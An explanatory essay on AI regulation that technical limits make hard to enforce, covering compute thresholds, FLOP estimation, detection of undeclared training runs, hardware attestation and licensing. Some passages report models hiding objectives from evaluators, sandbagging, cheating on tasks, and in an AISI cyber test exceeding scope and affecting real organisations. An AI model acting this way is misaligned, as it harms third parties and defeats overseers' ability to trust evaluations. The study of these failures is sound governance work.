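# AI rules that cannot be enforced until specific technical capabilities exist

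## What a rule needs before it can be enforced

Many rules for artificial intelligence depend on someone being able to measure, detect or prove a fact about a computer system. In several important cases, nobody can yet do this reliably. The missing ability is then a technical prerequisite of the rule, meaning that without it firms cannot comply or regulators cannot check that they have. This problem affects eight kinds of rule, some in force and some only proposed: compute thresholds (which attach legal duties to models trained with more than a set amount of computation), licences for advanced models, export controls on AI chips, treaties that would limit training, limits on the use of AI to do AI research, labels on AI-generated content, duties to erase data from trained models, and liability for harm that AI systems cause.

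California's Assembly Bill 2013 requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of the datasets they used, including where the data came from and whether it contains personal information or copyrighted work. A developer can write this summary quickly, but an official has little way to check whether it is true. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls it "extremely challenging" to check from the trained model alone. A model can memorise a text without ever reproducing it, so failing to extract the text does not prove that it was absent from the training data. The model also contains no trace of whether people consented to the use of their data. Even an official who has the dataset will struggle to find what the developer failed to disclose without knowing what to look for. The law therefore relies on self-reports, which are information about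 compliance that the regulated party provides and no outsider has checked. A data vendor or worker who knows that a report is false may have to prompt any check.

### Four steps

To enforce a rule, somebody has to detect a violation, tie it to a responsible party, prove it to the required standard, and then penalise the party or stop the conduct. Any of these steps can be impossible because a technical capability is missing, and the rule then cannot be enforced.

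Detection is hard when the regulated activity looks like ordinary business. To enforce a rule on large training runs, someone has to notice that a run is under way. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of twenty tools, describes classifiers that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, using signals such as power draw and network traffic. That figure holds for cloud data centres where customers cooperate. Nobody has systematically tested the classifiers on customers who disguise their work. Electricity use alone is a cruder signal, because climate simulations also draw a large, steady load, as long training runs do. No published study gives the rate of false alarms.

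Identifying who is responsible for an activity is a separate problem. Training computation is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplying two numbers. The language model BLOOM took about 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP to train. According to a RAND analysis that Ansari cites, a developer could in theory disguise a run of that size as 58 separate runs of 10²² FLOP. If the developer splits these runs among different cloud companies, each company may know who its customer is and still not know that the runs belong together.

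A violation may be impossible to prove even when everybody suspects the right party. The usual evidence about a model comes from evaluations, which test what it can do or tends to do. They can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but not that it lacks a hidden objective. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that a model that hides such an objective during testing leaves the same record as a model that never had one. In one set of experiments they cite, simple classifiers reading a model's internal activity caught 95–99% of deceptive answers at a false-alarm rate of 1%. But those testers had access to the model's internals, which independent verifiers working under current laws do not have. Legislators could narrow part of this gap by granting that access, without waiting for new technology.

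Hardware offers another kind of proof called attestation, a cryptographically signed statement from a device about its identity, its state or the work it has done. Nvidia's H100 chip has this function for cloud customers. According to Ansari, the protected mode it relies on does not yet cover work spread over several chips, whereas a frontier training run uses hundreds or thousands. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (Marino and Lane, 2026) also describes remote attestation, which would verify facts about an AI system without direct access to it, as an open problem.

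A court can impose a fine without any new technology, but stopping the prohibited conduct may require new technical capabilities. A cloud company can already suspend a customer's account. Switching off a smuggled chip remotely would require a lock built into it beforehand, and Ansari rates such locks as still needing research. Once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers produced by training, anyone can copy them and nobody can recall the model.

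### Complying and checking

Sometimes a firm can comply with a rule but the regulator cannot check whether it has. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has high-impact capabilities, and its developer has to notify the European Commission. The developer can calculate how much computation it used, but the Commission has no independent way to check the figure or to detect a training run that the developer didn't report. Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Technical Research and Talent is Needed for Effective AI Governance* that firms could meet the reporting duty, but no method existed to verify whether a large model was in training.

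Article 14 of the same Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems and intervene in their operation. But AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with software tools, decide in milliseconds. *Governance-as-Code* (2026) rejects the assumption that a person can meaningfully step in before such a system acts. Even a firm that wants to comply therefore has no obvious way to do so. In 2026 the EU revised the timetable for several duties on high-risk systems, as Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026) note in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*.

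The effect of a missing capability depends on whether firms or the regulator lack it. If firms lack it, the rule punishes honest firms that tried to comply and failed. Legislators occasionally set a standard that no one can yet meet deliberately, so that industry will develop the means to meet it (a technology-forcing rule). If only the regulator lacks the capability, honest firms bear the cost of complying, while a dishonest firm can avoid it by lying.

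Rules also differ in how far they fall short of being enforceable. Evaluations alone cannot enforce a ban on hidden objectives, and even a truthful report from the developer would not settle whether a model has one, because the developer may not know. A compute threshold works as long as firms report truthfully. Ansari found that the European, American and British schemes all relied on developers' own figures, with no independent technical check. Inspectors could start visiting data centres now, but visits take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. More money would pay for more inspections, but it would not reveal a hidden objective.

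Firms may still be complying with the law. Seth and Sankarapu distinguish legal sufficiency from verification feasibility. A company may satisfy the letter of a statute with its own documents and internal reviews even though outsiders cannot verify the underlying claim.

### How ready a tool is, and against whom

Ansari's hardware survey grades on-chip meters, off-switches and inspections on a four-step scale of readiness, adapted from the technology readiness levels (TRL 1 to 9) that engineers use. Policy papers often mention these tools together, as if all were equally available. *Beyond Training*, a companion paper (Ansari, 2026), applies much the same scale to tools for governing models in use, and adds rough times to two of the steps.

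| Readiness | What exists | Rough time to use | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployable | A working prototype or a production system (TRL 7–9) | Now | Suspending a cloud customer's account |
| Near-term | The technical basis; engineering remains (TRL 4–6) | 2–3 years | Estimating a chip's location from signal delays |
| Needs research | A plausible design without a working prototype (TRL 2–3) | 5–10 years | Tamper-resistant counting of FLOP on the chip |
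| Speculative | A concept (TRL 1) | No estimate | Training runs that start only when several governments sign cryptographically |

The ratings are judgements, made mostly by one person. A second rater regraded seven of the companion paper's twenty tools, agreed on five, and was one step more cautious on the other two. In that paper, "deployable" means only that the underlying technology is in commercial production, not that it will serve as evidence against someone trying to cheat.

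Enforcement depends heavily on how determined the cheat is. Ansari distinguishes three levels of adversary: companies, well-resourced non-state groups (such as a criminal organisation) and states. Suppose a chip keeps a signed record of how much computing it has done. A careless company will not tamper with the record but may forget to send it in, which automatic reporting would fix. A company that wants to avoid a fee might try to alter the chip's software. Signed software and secure start-up procedures can in principle prevent this, and high-end chips already have them in some form. A criminal group with physical access to the chip can attack the hardware itself. The record is of very little use against a state, which has specialist laboratories for taking chips apart and, more seriously, may be able to corrupt the design or manufacture so that every chip in a production run carries the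 same flaw.

Physical attacks are slow, however, and even a state could not plausibly alter thousands of chips one at a time. Ansari concludes that governance hardware does not have to be tamper-proof, as long as cheating costs companies and criminal groups more than complying, and attacks by states leave evidence that inspectors can find later. The International Atomic Energy Agency takes roughly the latter approach to nuclear material. This seems a sensible standard, though the evidence helps only where a state lets inspectors in.

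### From 2023 to 2026

Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023), a policy brief, warned that the four most popular proposals for regulating AI might be infeasible. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues published the full argument in a law review the next year, in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024). They examined disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing, and asked of each whether agreed engineering solutions existed (technical feasibility) and whether government had the capacity to carry it out (institutional feasibility). They found that disclosure may require information that nobody can collect, and that registration criteria may not track risk. Licensing needs standards that hold whatever the model is used for, and auditing needs uniform criteria that auditors can apply, both of which are difficult to write.

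Their account of technical failure covers conflicting definitions and conflicting aims as well as missing tools. A goal such as fairness has several mathematical definitions that conflict, so a regulator can have plenty of tools and no agreement on which to use. A tool can also work but undermine another of the law's aims, as when protecting privacy makes discrimination harder to reduce.

In their position paper, Reuel, Soder and colleagues compared policy documents from the EU, the United States and China with the state of technical research on data, computing, models and outputs. Chinese rules, for example, told recommendation services to stop the spread of "negative information", but the available methods for steering a model's behaviour could not guarantee results, and users could get round them. Reuel and colleagues wanted more research on such gaps and more technical experts in government.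 Guha's group looked at similar gaps and urged caution about heavy regulation, preferring incident reporting and supervised outside audits because the state needs to do less to run them.

A much larger group then drew up a research agenda. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, sorted the missing tools by six capacities:

- assessment, or evaluating systems and their effects
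- access to systems and to information about them
- verification of claims about them
- security against theft, tampering and misuse
- operationalisation, the turning of legal goals into technical procedures
- ecosystem monitoring, which follows how the field as a whole develops

The survey paired the first four with four targets: data, compute, models and algorithms, and deployment. The remaining two span all the targets. Pairing verification with compute, for instance, gives the problem of confirming a chip's location. The survey did not claim that every problem on its list has a solution, and it said that solving all of them would still not solve AI governance.

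These works identified gaps, and newer studies assessing those gaps report mixed results. Ansari's September 2026 survey of tools for models in use found that fifteen of twenty rest on technology already in commercial production, but none is adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself. The April hardware survey found that the tools a treaty would need most are the least mature. Laws have also multiplied. Seth and Sankarapu count seventeen instruments that at least thirteen jurisdictions adopted or strengthened between 2019 and early 2026. They examined seven closely and found none under which outside verifiers could check every kind of claim at stake. California's SB-53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, addresses catastrophic risk, as did SB-1047, an earlier bill that the governor vetoed, but it drops that bill's requirement for a third party to judge safety.

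### What technology does not cure

A regulator with every tool on these lists could still fail for lack of people. Guha and colleagues found no American agency well placed or funded to audit AI. One Justice Department programme on civil rights and AI listed a single attorney at the time and had asked for 24 full-time staff. Recruitment is a long-standing weakness. Reuel, Soder and colleagues cite graduation data from 2017 in which fewer than 1% of new American PhDs in AI went into government and over 65% went into industry. Licensing would need a dedicated agency and clear criteria, and Stanford HAI expected setting these up to take months if not years. Marino and Lane think software will have to take over most compliance work, which might ease the shortage. But their automated inspector needs trustworthy information about the system it inspects, which again requires attestation.

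Jurisdiction is a separate obstacle. Cutting off a cloud customer is among the most mature enforcement tools, but the customer can move to a provider in a laxer country or buy its own machines. Remote off-switches would reach further, but they would give the few states that produce advanced chips power over other countries' computing. Ansari expects importing states to resist that, and rates remote disablement as technically in need of research and politically speculative.

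Governments may also not want the power to enforce a rule. In June 2026 the White House issued an order under which leading AI developers can voluntarily share models with federal evaluators. According to a Hoover Institution paper, the order expressly states that it must not be read as authorising mandatory licensing, and the president had withdrawn a more ambitious draft. Better evaluations would give federal evaluators more to report but would not give them the power to refuse a licence.

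## Compute thresholds and the measurement of training runs

Legislators who want extra duties for the most capable AI models need a way to identify those models, preferably before anyone uses them. The European Union and three American states use training computation. Before training starts, a developer knows roughly how much computation it will use, and the amount tends to rise with the model's abilities and the money spent on it. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) judged the other available measures worse for use before release.

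### The rules in late 2026

The EU AI Act presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP pose systemic risk, meaning a risk, specific to the most advanced models, of serious harm across the EU market. Developers can try to rebut this presumption. The Commission explains how it interprets these provisions in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines don't bind developers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

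The American figure, 10²⁶ operations, is ten times higher. It comes from President Biden's executive order of October 2023, when no model on the market had reached it, as Maldonado recounts in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California, New York and Illinois kept the number. New York's RAISE Act at first also had a $100 million floor on computing costs and covered distilled models, which are smaller models trained on the outputs of larger ones. Amendments in March 2026 replaced both provisions with California's wording.

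| Law | Computation trigger | Test for the heavier duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | None, but the developer can contest the classification | Duties apply since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Annual revenue above $500 million | In force |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | More than 10²⁶ operations | As in California | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
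| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Annual revenue above $500 million | Takes effect 1 January 2027, with many duties from 2028 |

The Illinois governor signed the state's AI safety law on 6 July 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists the same starting date for the Illinois and New York laws. In the EU, developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

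Most of SB 53's duties apply only when the model is large enough and the company's revenue is high enough (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). A laboratory with billions in investment but few sales would be exempt from the heavier duties, regardless of what it trained.

A bipartisan House draft would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The 10²⁶ figure might remain in use even then, since Maldonado finds the same definition in a federal draft called the Great American AI Act.

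### What the developer has to count

All four laws leave developers to count their own compute. In the EU, a developer should estimate the total before the main training run begins, because by then it has had to reserve the chips. If the estimate is above 10²⁵ FLOP, the developer has two weeks to notify the Commission, giving the figure to two significant digits and explaining how it was calculated. If the estimate is lower, the developer has to keep tracking the total throughout the model's life. California's law covers a company as soon as it starts training a model it intends to take past the threshold.

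In 2024 Reuel and colleagues still listed how to measure training computation, and what to include in it, as open questions. The Commission's guidelines answer both, at least for legal purposes. As a general rule, developers count all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities, including pre-training (the long first run on a very large body of data), fine-tuning on narrower data, and reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and training rewards its better attempts.

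A developer counts the computation used to generate synthetic data, which other models produce for training, if that data is not publicly accessible. If the developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it counts the computation for all 100. It does not count the computation for safety tests, failed experiments whose results it discarded, or training a separate reward model that scores answers during reinforcement learning. It can also leave out the computation that trained the larger "parent" model in distillation.

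These choices about what to count are defensible, but they make the legal total hard to observe from outside. A job that generates training data (counted) can look identical on the chips to one that tests a finished model (not counted). Even a perfect meter on every chip would therefore not produce the legal total unless someone also recorded what each job was for.

The American definition is shorter. SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), includes compute from the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. It does not mention synthetic data, and it gives no estimation method or margin of error. A developer could reasonably calculate different compute totals for the same model under the EU and California rules.

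The Commission accepts a compute estimate if, in the developer's best judgement, it is within 30% of the true figure, with the margin calculated on the reported number. A developer that honestly reports 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP may therefore have used as much as 1.17 × 10²⁵, which is above the 10²⁵ threshold. This hardly matters for models far from the threshold, but for those close to it, the Commission would struggle to tell an honest error from a deliberate underestimate.

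A company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes responsible for the result as a provider only if the modification used more than a third of the original model's training computation, according to Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. If the company can't find out the original figure and the original model already poses systemic risk, it uses a third of the legal threshold (about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP).

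### Two ways to estimate a training run

One method starts from the model and its data. For a large standard language model, training computation is approximately

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens, or fragments of text, that it processes in training. The six comes from the arithmetic of training. Each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition when the model processes a token, and working out how to adjust the parameter afterwards takes about twice as much again.

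In the Commission's example, the formula gives about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP for a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens. A model with 100 billion parameters would reach the EU threshold after training on about 17 trillion tokens. The formula works for dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. Many newer models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so using the full parameter count would overstate their training compute.

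The other method starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is the running time in seconds, H is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, and U is the utilisation, meaning the average share of that peak the chips achieve. Chips in a large run never sustain their peak speed for long, because they spend time waiting for data and for each other.

Suppose a company trains a model on 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 days. The Commission uses a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second for this chip. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds, so at 40% utilisation the total is

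20,000 × 7,776,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 ≈ 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Utilisation is usually the least certain of the four inputs. At 30% the total would be about 4.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and at 50% about 7.7 × 10²⁵. Both totals, like the one at 40%, are well above the EU threshold and below the American one. At 40% utilisation, the run would pass 10²⁵ FLOP after about 15 days but would need about 146 days to reach 10²⁶. Reaching 10²⁶ in 90 days would require an average utilisation of 65%.

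If the company later spent another 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP on reinforcement learning, the model would cross the American line even though no single run had. The total also depends on the number format. An H100 can do roughly twice as many operations per second with eight-bit numbers as with the sixteen-bit numbers assumed here, and the Commission counts operations equally regardless of precision. A run entirely in eight-bit numbers, at the same utilisation, would total about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. An outsider who knew the number of chips and the dates, but not the format, could place this run on the wrong side of the American line.

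### What outsiders can check

Erben and colleagues distinguish between checking the compute figure a company has declared and finding a training run it has not declared. Checking a declared figure is much easier because two methods of estimating compute draw on different records and should roughly agree.

Suppose the company in the example says that its model has 500 billion parameters and was trained on 20 trillion tokens. The first formula gives 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which fits the hardware estimate. If the company claimed only 3 trillion tokens, the formula would give 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the EU threshold, but the estimate from its chip records would be almost seven times as high. To hide the discrepancy, the company would also have to falsify its chip records to match its claim about the data. An auditor can make this comparison with existing technology but needs access to both sets of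 records.

Finding an undeclared run is harder. Cloud companies know which chips each customer has rented, for how many hours and with what network connections, because they need this information for billing. Ansari describes a proposal for these companies to add up each customer's chip-hours and issue a warning when the total reaches set fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. This could begin now, but each company sees only its own customers, and a developer that owns its data centre has no cloud provider to report it.

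A reporting rule for large clusters can also miss big training runs. Biden's order required reporting of clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second. The 20,000 chips in the example have a combined peak of about 2 × 10¹⁹, a fifth of that threshold, yet they could train a model past the EU threshold in just over two weeks.

A utility can see how much electricity a data centre uses, and infrared images can reveal the heat from an undeclared one. BLOOM used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day in training, an average of 150 kilowatts. The 20,000 chips in the example would draw about 14 megawatts at full power, excluding cooling, so the building would be difficult to hide. The company could more easily pretend that the building was serving customers, because the electricity meter does not show what the chips are computing.

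Workload classifiers are meant to fill in that missing information. They use data on power draw, network traffic, and how busy the chips and their memory are. They could also use the share of instructions that are multiply-and-accumulate steps, since neural networks consist largely of such steps. The 95% accuracy that Ansari reports came from classifiers trained on datasets such as the MIT Supercloud Dataset, which records jobs on a university's computing cluster, where users had no reason to disguise their work.

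A company could try to hide a training run by running other work on the same chips, slowing the training down, adding useless computation to change the pattern, or dividing the job between providers. Ansari notes that a classifier's accuracy falls when a customer spreads training across providers; the effect of the other methods remains untested. Disguising a run would take time and money, which might deter some firms. But a classifier trained only on undisguised runs offers little assurance that it would detect disguised ones.

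Even with cooperative customers, a classifier that is 95% accurate can still produce mostly false alarms. A cloud company might host 10,000 large jobs in a year, of which 50 are training runs that a regulator cares about. A classifier that is wrong 5% of the time on both kinds of job would find about 48 of the 50 and also flag nearly 500 others. The regulator could use these flags to decide where to ask questions, but not as grounds for a fine. Counting operations on the chip itself would give better evidence, but tamper-resistant meters still need research.

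### When the number is right and the risk is elsewhere

The threshold could select the wrong models even if everyone reported training computation accurately. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that the link between pre-training computation and capability has weakened, because developers now make much of their progress in other ways.

Distillation shows most clearly how a capable model can stay below a compute threshold. A company might train one model with 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and use it to teach a smaller one with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The smaller model gains much of the larger one's ability. Under the Commission's guidelines, the company counts the compute used to generate any private training data but not the compute used to train the larger model, so the smaller model stays below the EU threshold. New York's original law would have covered some distilled models, but the amendments removed that coverage.

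Developers can also build on an existing model's parameters instead of training from scratch. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) estimated that reuse can cut the computation needed by a factor of up to about ten, and recommended that regulators account for this saving when they apply a threshold to a reused model. The paper also found that fine-tuning with 15% of the original training computation could produce new general capabilities, which Biden's order did not account for.

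Lawmakers have since partly closed these gaps. SB 53 counts fine-tuning, and the Commission tells developers to include the computation behind any existing parameters they build into a new model. The rules for outside modifiers look weaker. If 15% is enough to create new general capabilities, a company could add them to someone else's model and stay well below the one-third threshold at which it would normally become the provider.

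Computation used after training poses another problem. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering, and Maldonado observes that much of their computation comes from answering queries. The thresholds count the reinforcement learning that teaches these models to reason but not the computation used for each answer, so a user can get more out of the same model by paying for longer reasoning without changing its legal status. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) proposes more transparency and oversight at new technical bottlenecks in response to such changes.

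Better algorithms and cheaper chips also make a fixed threshold less effective over time. Better algorithms let developers reach a given level of ability with less computation, so dangerous models may appear below the threshold. Cheaper chips make the threshold less expensive to cross. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), a law review article, cites a projection that the cost of training a model with 10²⁶ operations would fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million by 2029. In February 2025, Grok 3 became the first model to pass the American threshold. Maldonado cites projections by the research group Epoch AI that about 30 notable models will exceed it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

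### A first filter, and the alternatives

Defenders of thresholds accept most of this criticism. Erben and colleagues recommend using computation only to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models, which regulators would then examine more closely. They also recommend reviewing the threshold regularly. On this view, catching a few harmless models matters little, because regulators can release them after examining them.

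The EU has more ways than the American states to correct for a compute threshold that misclassifies a model. A developer above the EU threshold can argue that its model falls short of the most advanced ones, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. The Commission can also change the threshold. California's SB 53 has no comparable process for individual models. An earlier version of the bill let the attorney general adjust which developers it covered, but legislators removed that power, according to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. California's Department of Technology will instead make yearly recommendations to the Legislature, the first by 1 January 2027, and a model below the threshold will not be reconsidered unless the Legislature changes the law.

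One alternative is to regulate companies according to what they spend. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan 2025) argues that frontier laws should cover large developers instead of particular models, and suggests yearly spending on AI research or computation as a possible trigger. A Michigan bill similarly covered any company that had spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model (Reason Foundation, *California's AI law works by staying narrow*).

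A spending test works well for distillation and reasoning because a company that trains a large teacher model or buys huge amounts of computing stays covered however it divides the work. Financial auditors already check company accounts, but someone still has to decide which salaries, chips and failed experiments count as AI development. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) treats cost and computation together as measures on which AI laws depend. A spending test would not cover a small team that cheaply modifies a powerful published model.

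Maldonado would prefer a definition based on capability, which the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would write and update. This comes closest to what legislators care about, but it gives up the main practical advantage of computation, since nobody can test a model before it exists. It would also depend on evaluations whose reliability is in doubt. The EU's combination of the two seems more sensible for now, because computation brings a model to the regulator's attention early and evidence about its abilities can then change the result.

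### Dependent on self-report

Compute thresholds are only partly enforceable. An official with the right records could prove that a declared figure was badly wrong, and in the EU the Commission can fine a developer that failed to notify it. Detection is the weak step, because a company that doesn't declare a run, trains in its own data centre and passes the work off as ordinary business may well go unnoticed unless an employee or supplier speaks up.

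Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describe SB 53 as trusting companies to disclose their practices while government bodies gain the power to verify what they claim. That power is still limited. Americans for Responsible Innovation objected in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and relies on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Whistleblowers do provide some check, because a frontier training run involves many people and SB 53 protects those who report, but whether anyone reports a violation is still a matter of luck.

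In September 2026, California's governor ordered state agencies to draw up recommendations on mandatory independent verification by mid-November (Moses, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026). SB 53 also requires the Department of Technology to consider in its yearly review whether outsiders can verify whom the law covers.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as passed by the legislature, goes further by requiring large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028 and give it access to unredacted documents. But this duty applies only to companies that meet the definition of a large frontier developer, so a company that understates its computation and claims to fall outside the law would have no auditor to contradict it.

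## Licensing and the reliability of evaluations

Under the laws compared so far, each developer decides whether its model is safe enough to release. Licensing would give that decision to a public office. The developer would first submit evidence of what the model can do, how it tends to behave and what safeguards it has. The office would compare this evidence with a legal standard of acceptable risk, then approve the release, refuse it, or approve it with conditions, such as allowing only vetted customers to use the strongest functions. It could withdraw the licence later. A compute threshold could determine which developers must apply, but the office would need evaluations to decide which models to approve.

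### How close the United States has come

Congress has not created such a licence. The White House order of June 2026 set up only voluntary testing. Hess (2026), in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, reported that in late July it was still unclear how the review would work, what counted as a frontier model and whether the scheme was truly voluntary. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks*, reported that the White House announced the finished framework in August but did not publish it. Outsiders therefore cannot tell what a model has to do to pass.

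Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would come closer to a licence. According to a Reuters report summarised in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), developers would have a duty to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and the government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe. A company could challenge that decision in federal court. By mid-September, the negotiators had not published any text and were still arguing about who should run the safety tests.

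The most detailed proposal is a bipartisan U.S. House bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which would license the testers instead of the models. The Commerce Department would license "independent verification organizations", and the largest developers would each have to hire one. This requirement would apply to developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. The verifier would have access to the developer's staff, systems and unredacted records. At least every six months, it would report whether the developer was keeping catastrophic risk at an acceptable level.

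The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with weapons, serious crimes that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or the model's escape from human control. Under the bill, the risk is acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh it.

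A developer would not need its verifier's approval before each release, but a verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. The burden of proof would be on the Secretary to show that a model is dangerous, whereas an applicant for a licence has to show that its model is safe enough.

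Even so, the bill assumes a lot about the state of testing. Before licensing a verifier, Commerce would have to find every element of the verifier's plan "adequate to ensure" that the models it assesses reach the acceptable level. An official who took this condition literally might be unable to license anyone. Supporters see the bill's flexibility as the answer. Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, praises the bill for letting competing verifiers improve their methods instead of fixing one method in law. But developers would choose their own verifiers and might prefer a lenient one. The bill counters this with conflict-of-interest rules and the threat of losing the licence. Lawsuits would add little pressure, because verifiers would be immune from claims over catastrophic harm except in cases of wilful misconduct.

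| Measure | Could the government stop a release? | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| White House testing framework | No, participation is voluntary | Announced in August 2026, text unpublished |
| Senate draft | Yes, for certain models, subject to challenge in court | No public text by mid-September 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | Only by emergency order, after finding an imminent catastrophic risk | In two House committees since 23 July 2026 |

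LegiScan's tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), listed no further action on the House bill in early September. Anthropic has drafted its own bill, which leaked in October. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) describes it as a variation on the FRONTIER Act, stronger in some ways and weaker in others.

### From clean tests to safe use

A licensing office would have to use a limited number of tests to predict how a model will behave for millions of users. Even under ideal conditions, making that prediction takes a great many tests.

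Suppose testers run a model n times on tasks typical of its future use. The runs are independent and none goes wrong. If the model's true failure rate is p, the probability of this clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with it, at 95% confidence, is the value of p for which

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

When p is small, this gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So 300 clean runs show that the failure rate is below about 1%. Showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million clean runs. If each run were a long software task costing $10 in computing, the tests would cost $30 million. At a failure rate of one in a million, a model that handled 100 million requests a day could still fail about 100 times a day, though perhaps few of those failures would do serious harm.

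Refusing a licence takes far less evidence than granting one. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, by asking it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the test and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). That is a rate of 21%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11% to 35%, so it doesn't take three million trials to see a problem. But if the model had stayed within scope in all 43 runs, the true failure rate could still have been as high as 7%.

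The calculation also assumes that the runs resemble real use. Forty-three attempts at one hacking challenge provide little evidence of how a model would manage a company's accounts. A thousand slight variations on one task are also not a thousand independent trials, because the model may get all of them right or wrong for the same reason.

### When tests underestimate ability

Many arguments for a model's safety rest on what it cannot do. A model that can't help anyone build a weapon is safe in that respect, whatever it is inclined to do. But testers can measure only the ability they manage to draw out of the model. This process, called elicitation, can involve writing better instructions, giving the model software tools and more time, or training it further on similar tasks. In cybersecurity tests, testers normally also switch off the safeguards that would make the model refuse. A poor score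 may mean that the model lacks the ability, or that the testers did not find a way to elicit it, and millions of users will later have more time to look for one.

OpenAI faced this uncertainty with GPT-6 Astra in August 2026. After internal tests, the company said it "cannot rule out" critical hacking ability, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It expanded testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. By the September launch, OpenAI had rated the model critical, meaning it can potentially find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human help. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that a limited set of organisations got the model first, and that OpenAI kept its strongest hacking functions for a small group of trusted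 testers. The company had treated an inconclusive result as a reason for caution, and the later rating supported that decision. A licensing office could do the same by requiring developers to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability.

A model may also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, looked for this in GPT-5 before its release in 2025. It had another AI system read the reasoning GPT-5 wrote out before answering and look for signs of deliberate failure. In its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), METR judged such underperformance unlikely. The same review found many cases in which the model had cheated on its tasks.

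METR also gave OpenAI a checklist of questions about the model, and the answers made METR more confident that its results were not misleading. But a model that left its intentions out of its written reasoning could pass the review, and the checklist relies on OpenAI's reports about its own model. METR expected the approach to need considerable work as models improve.

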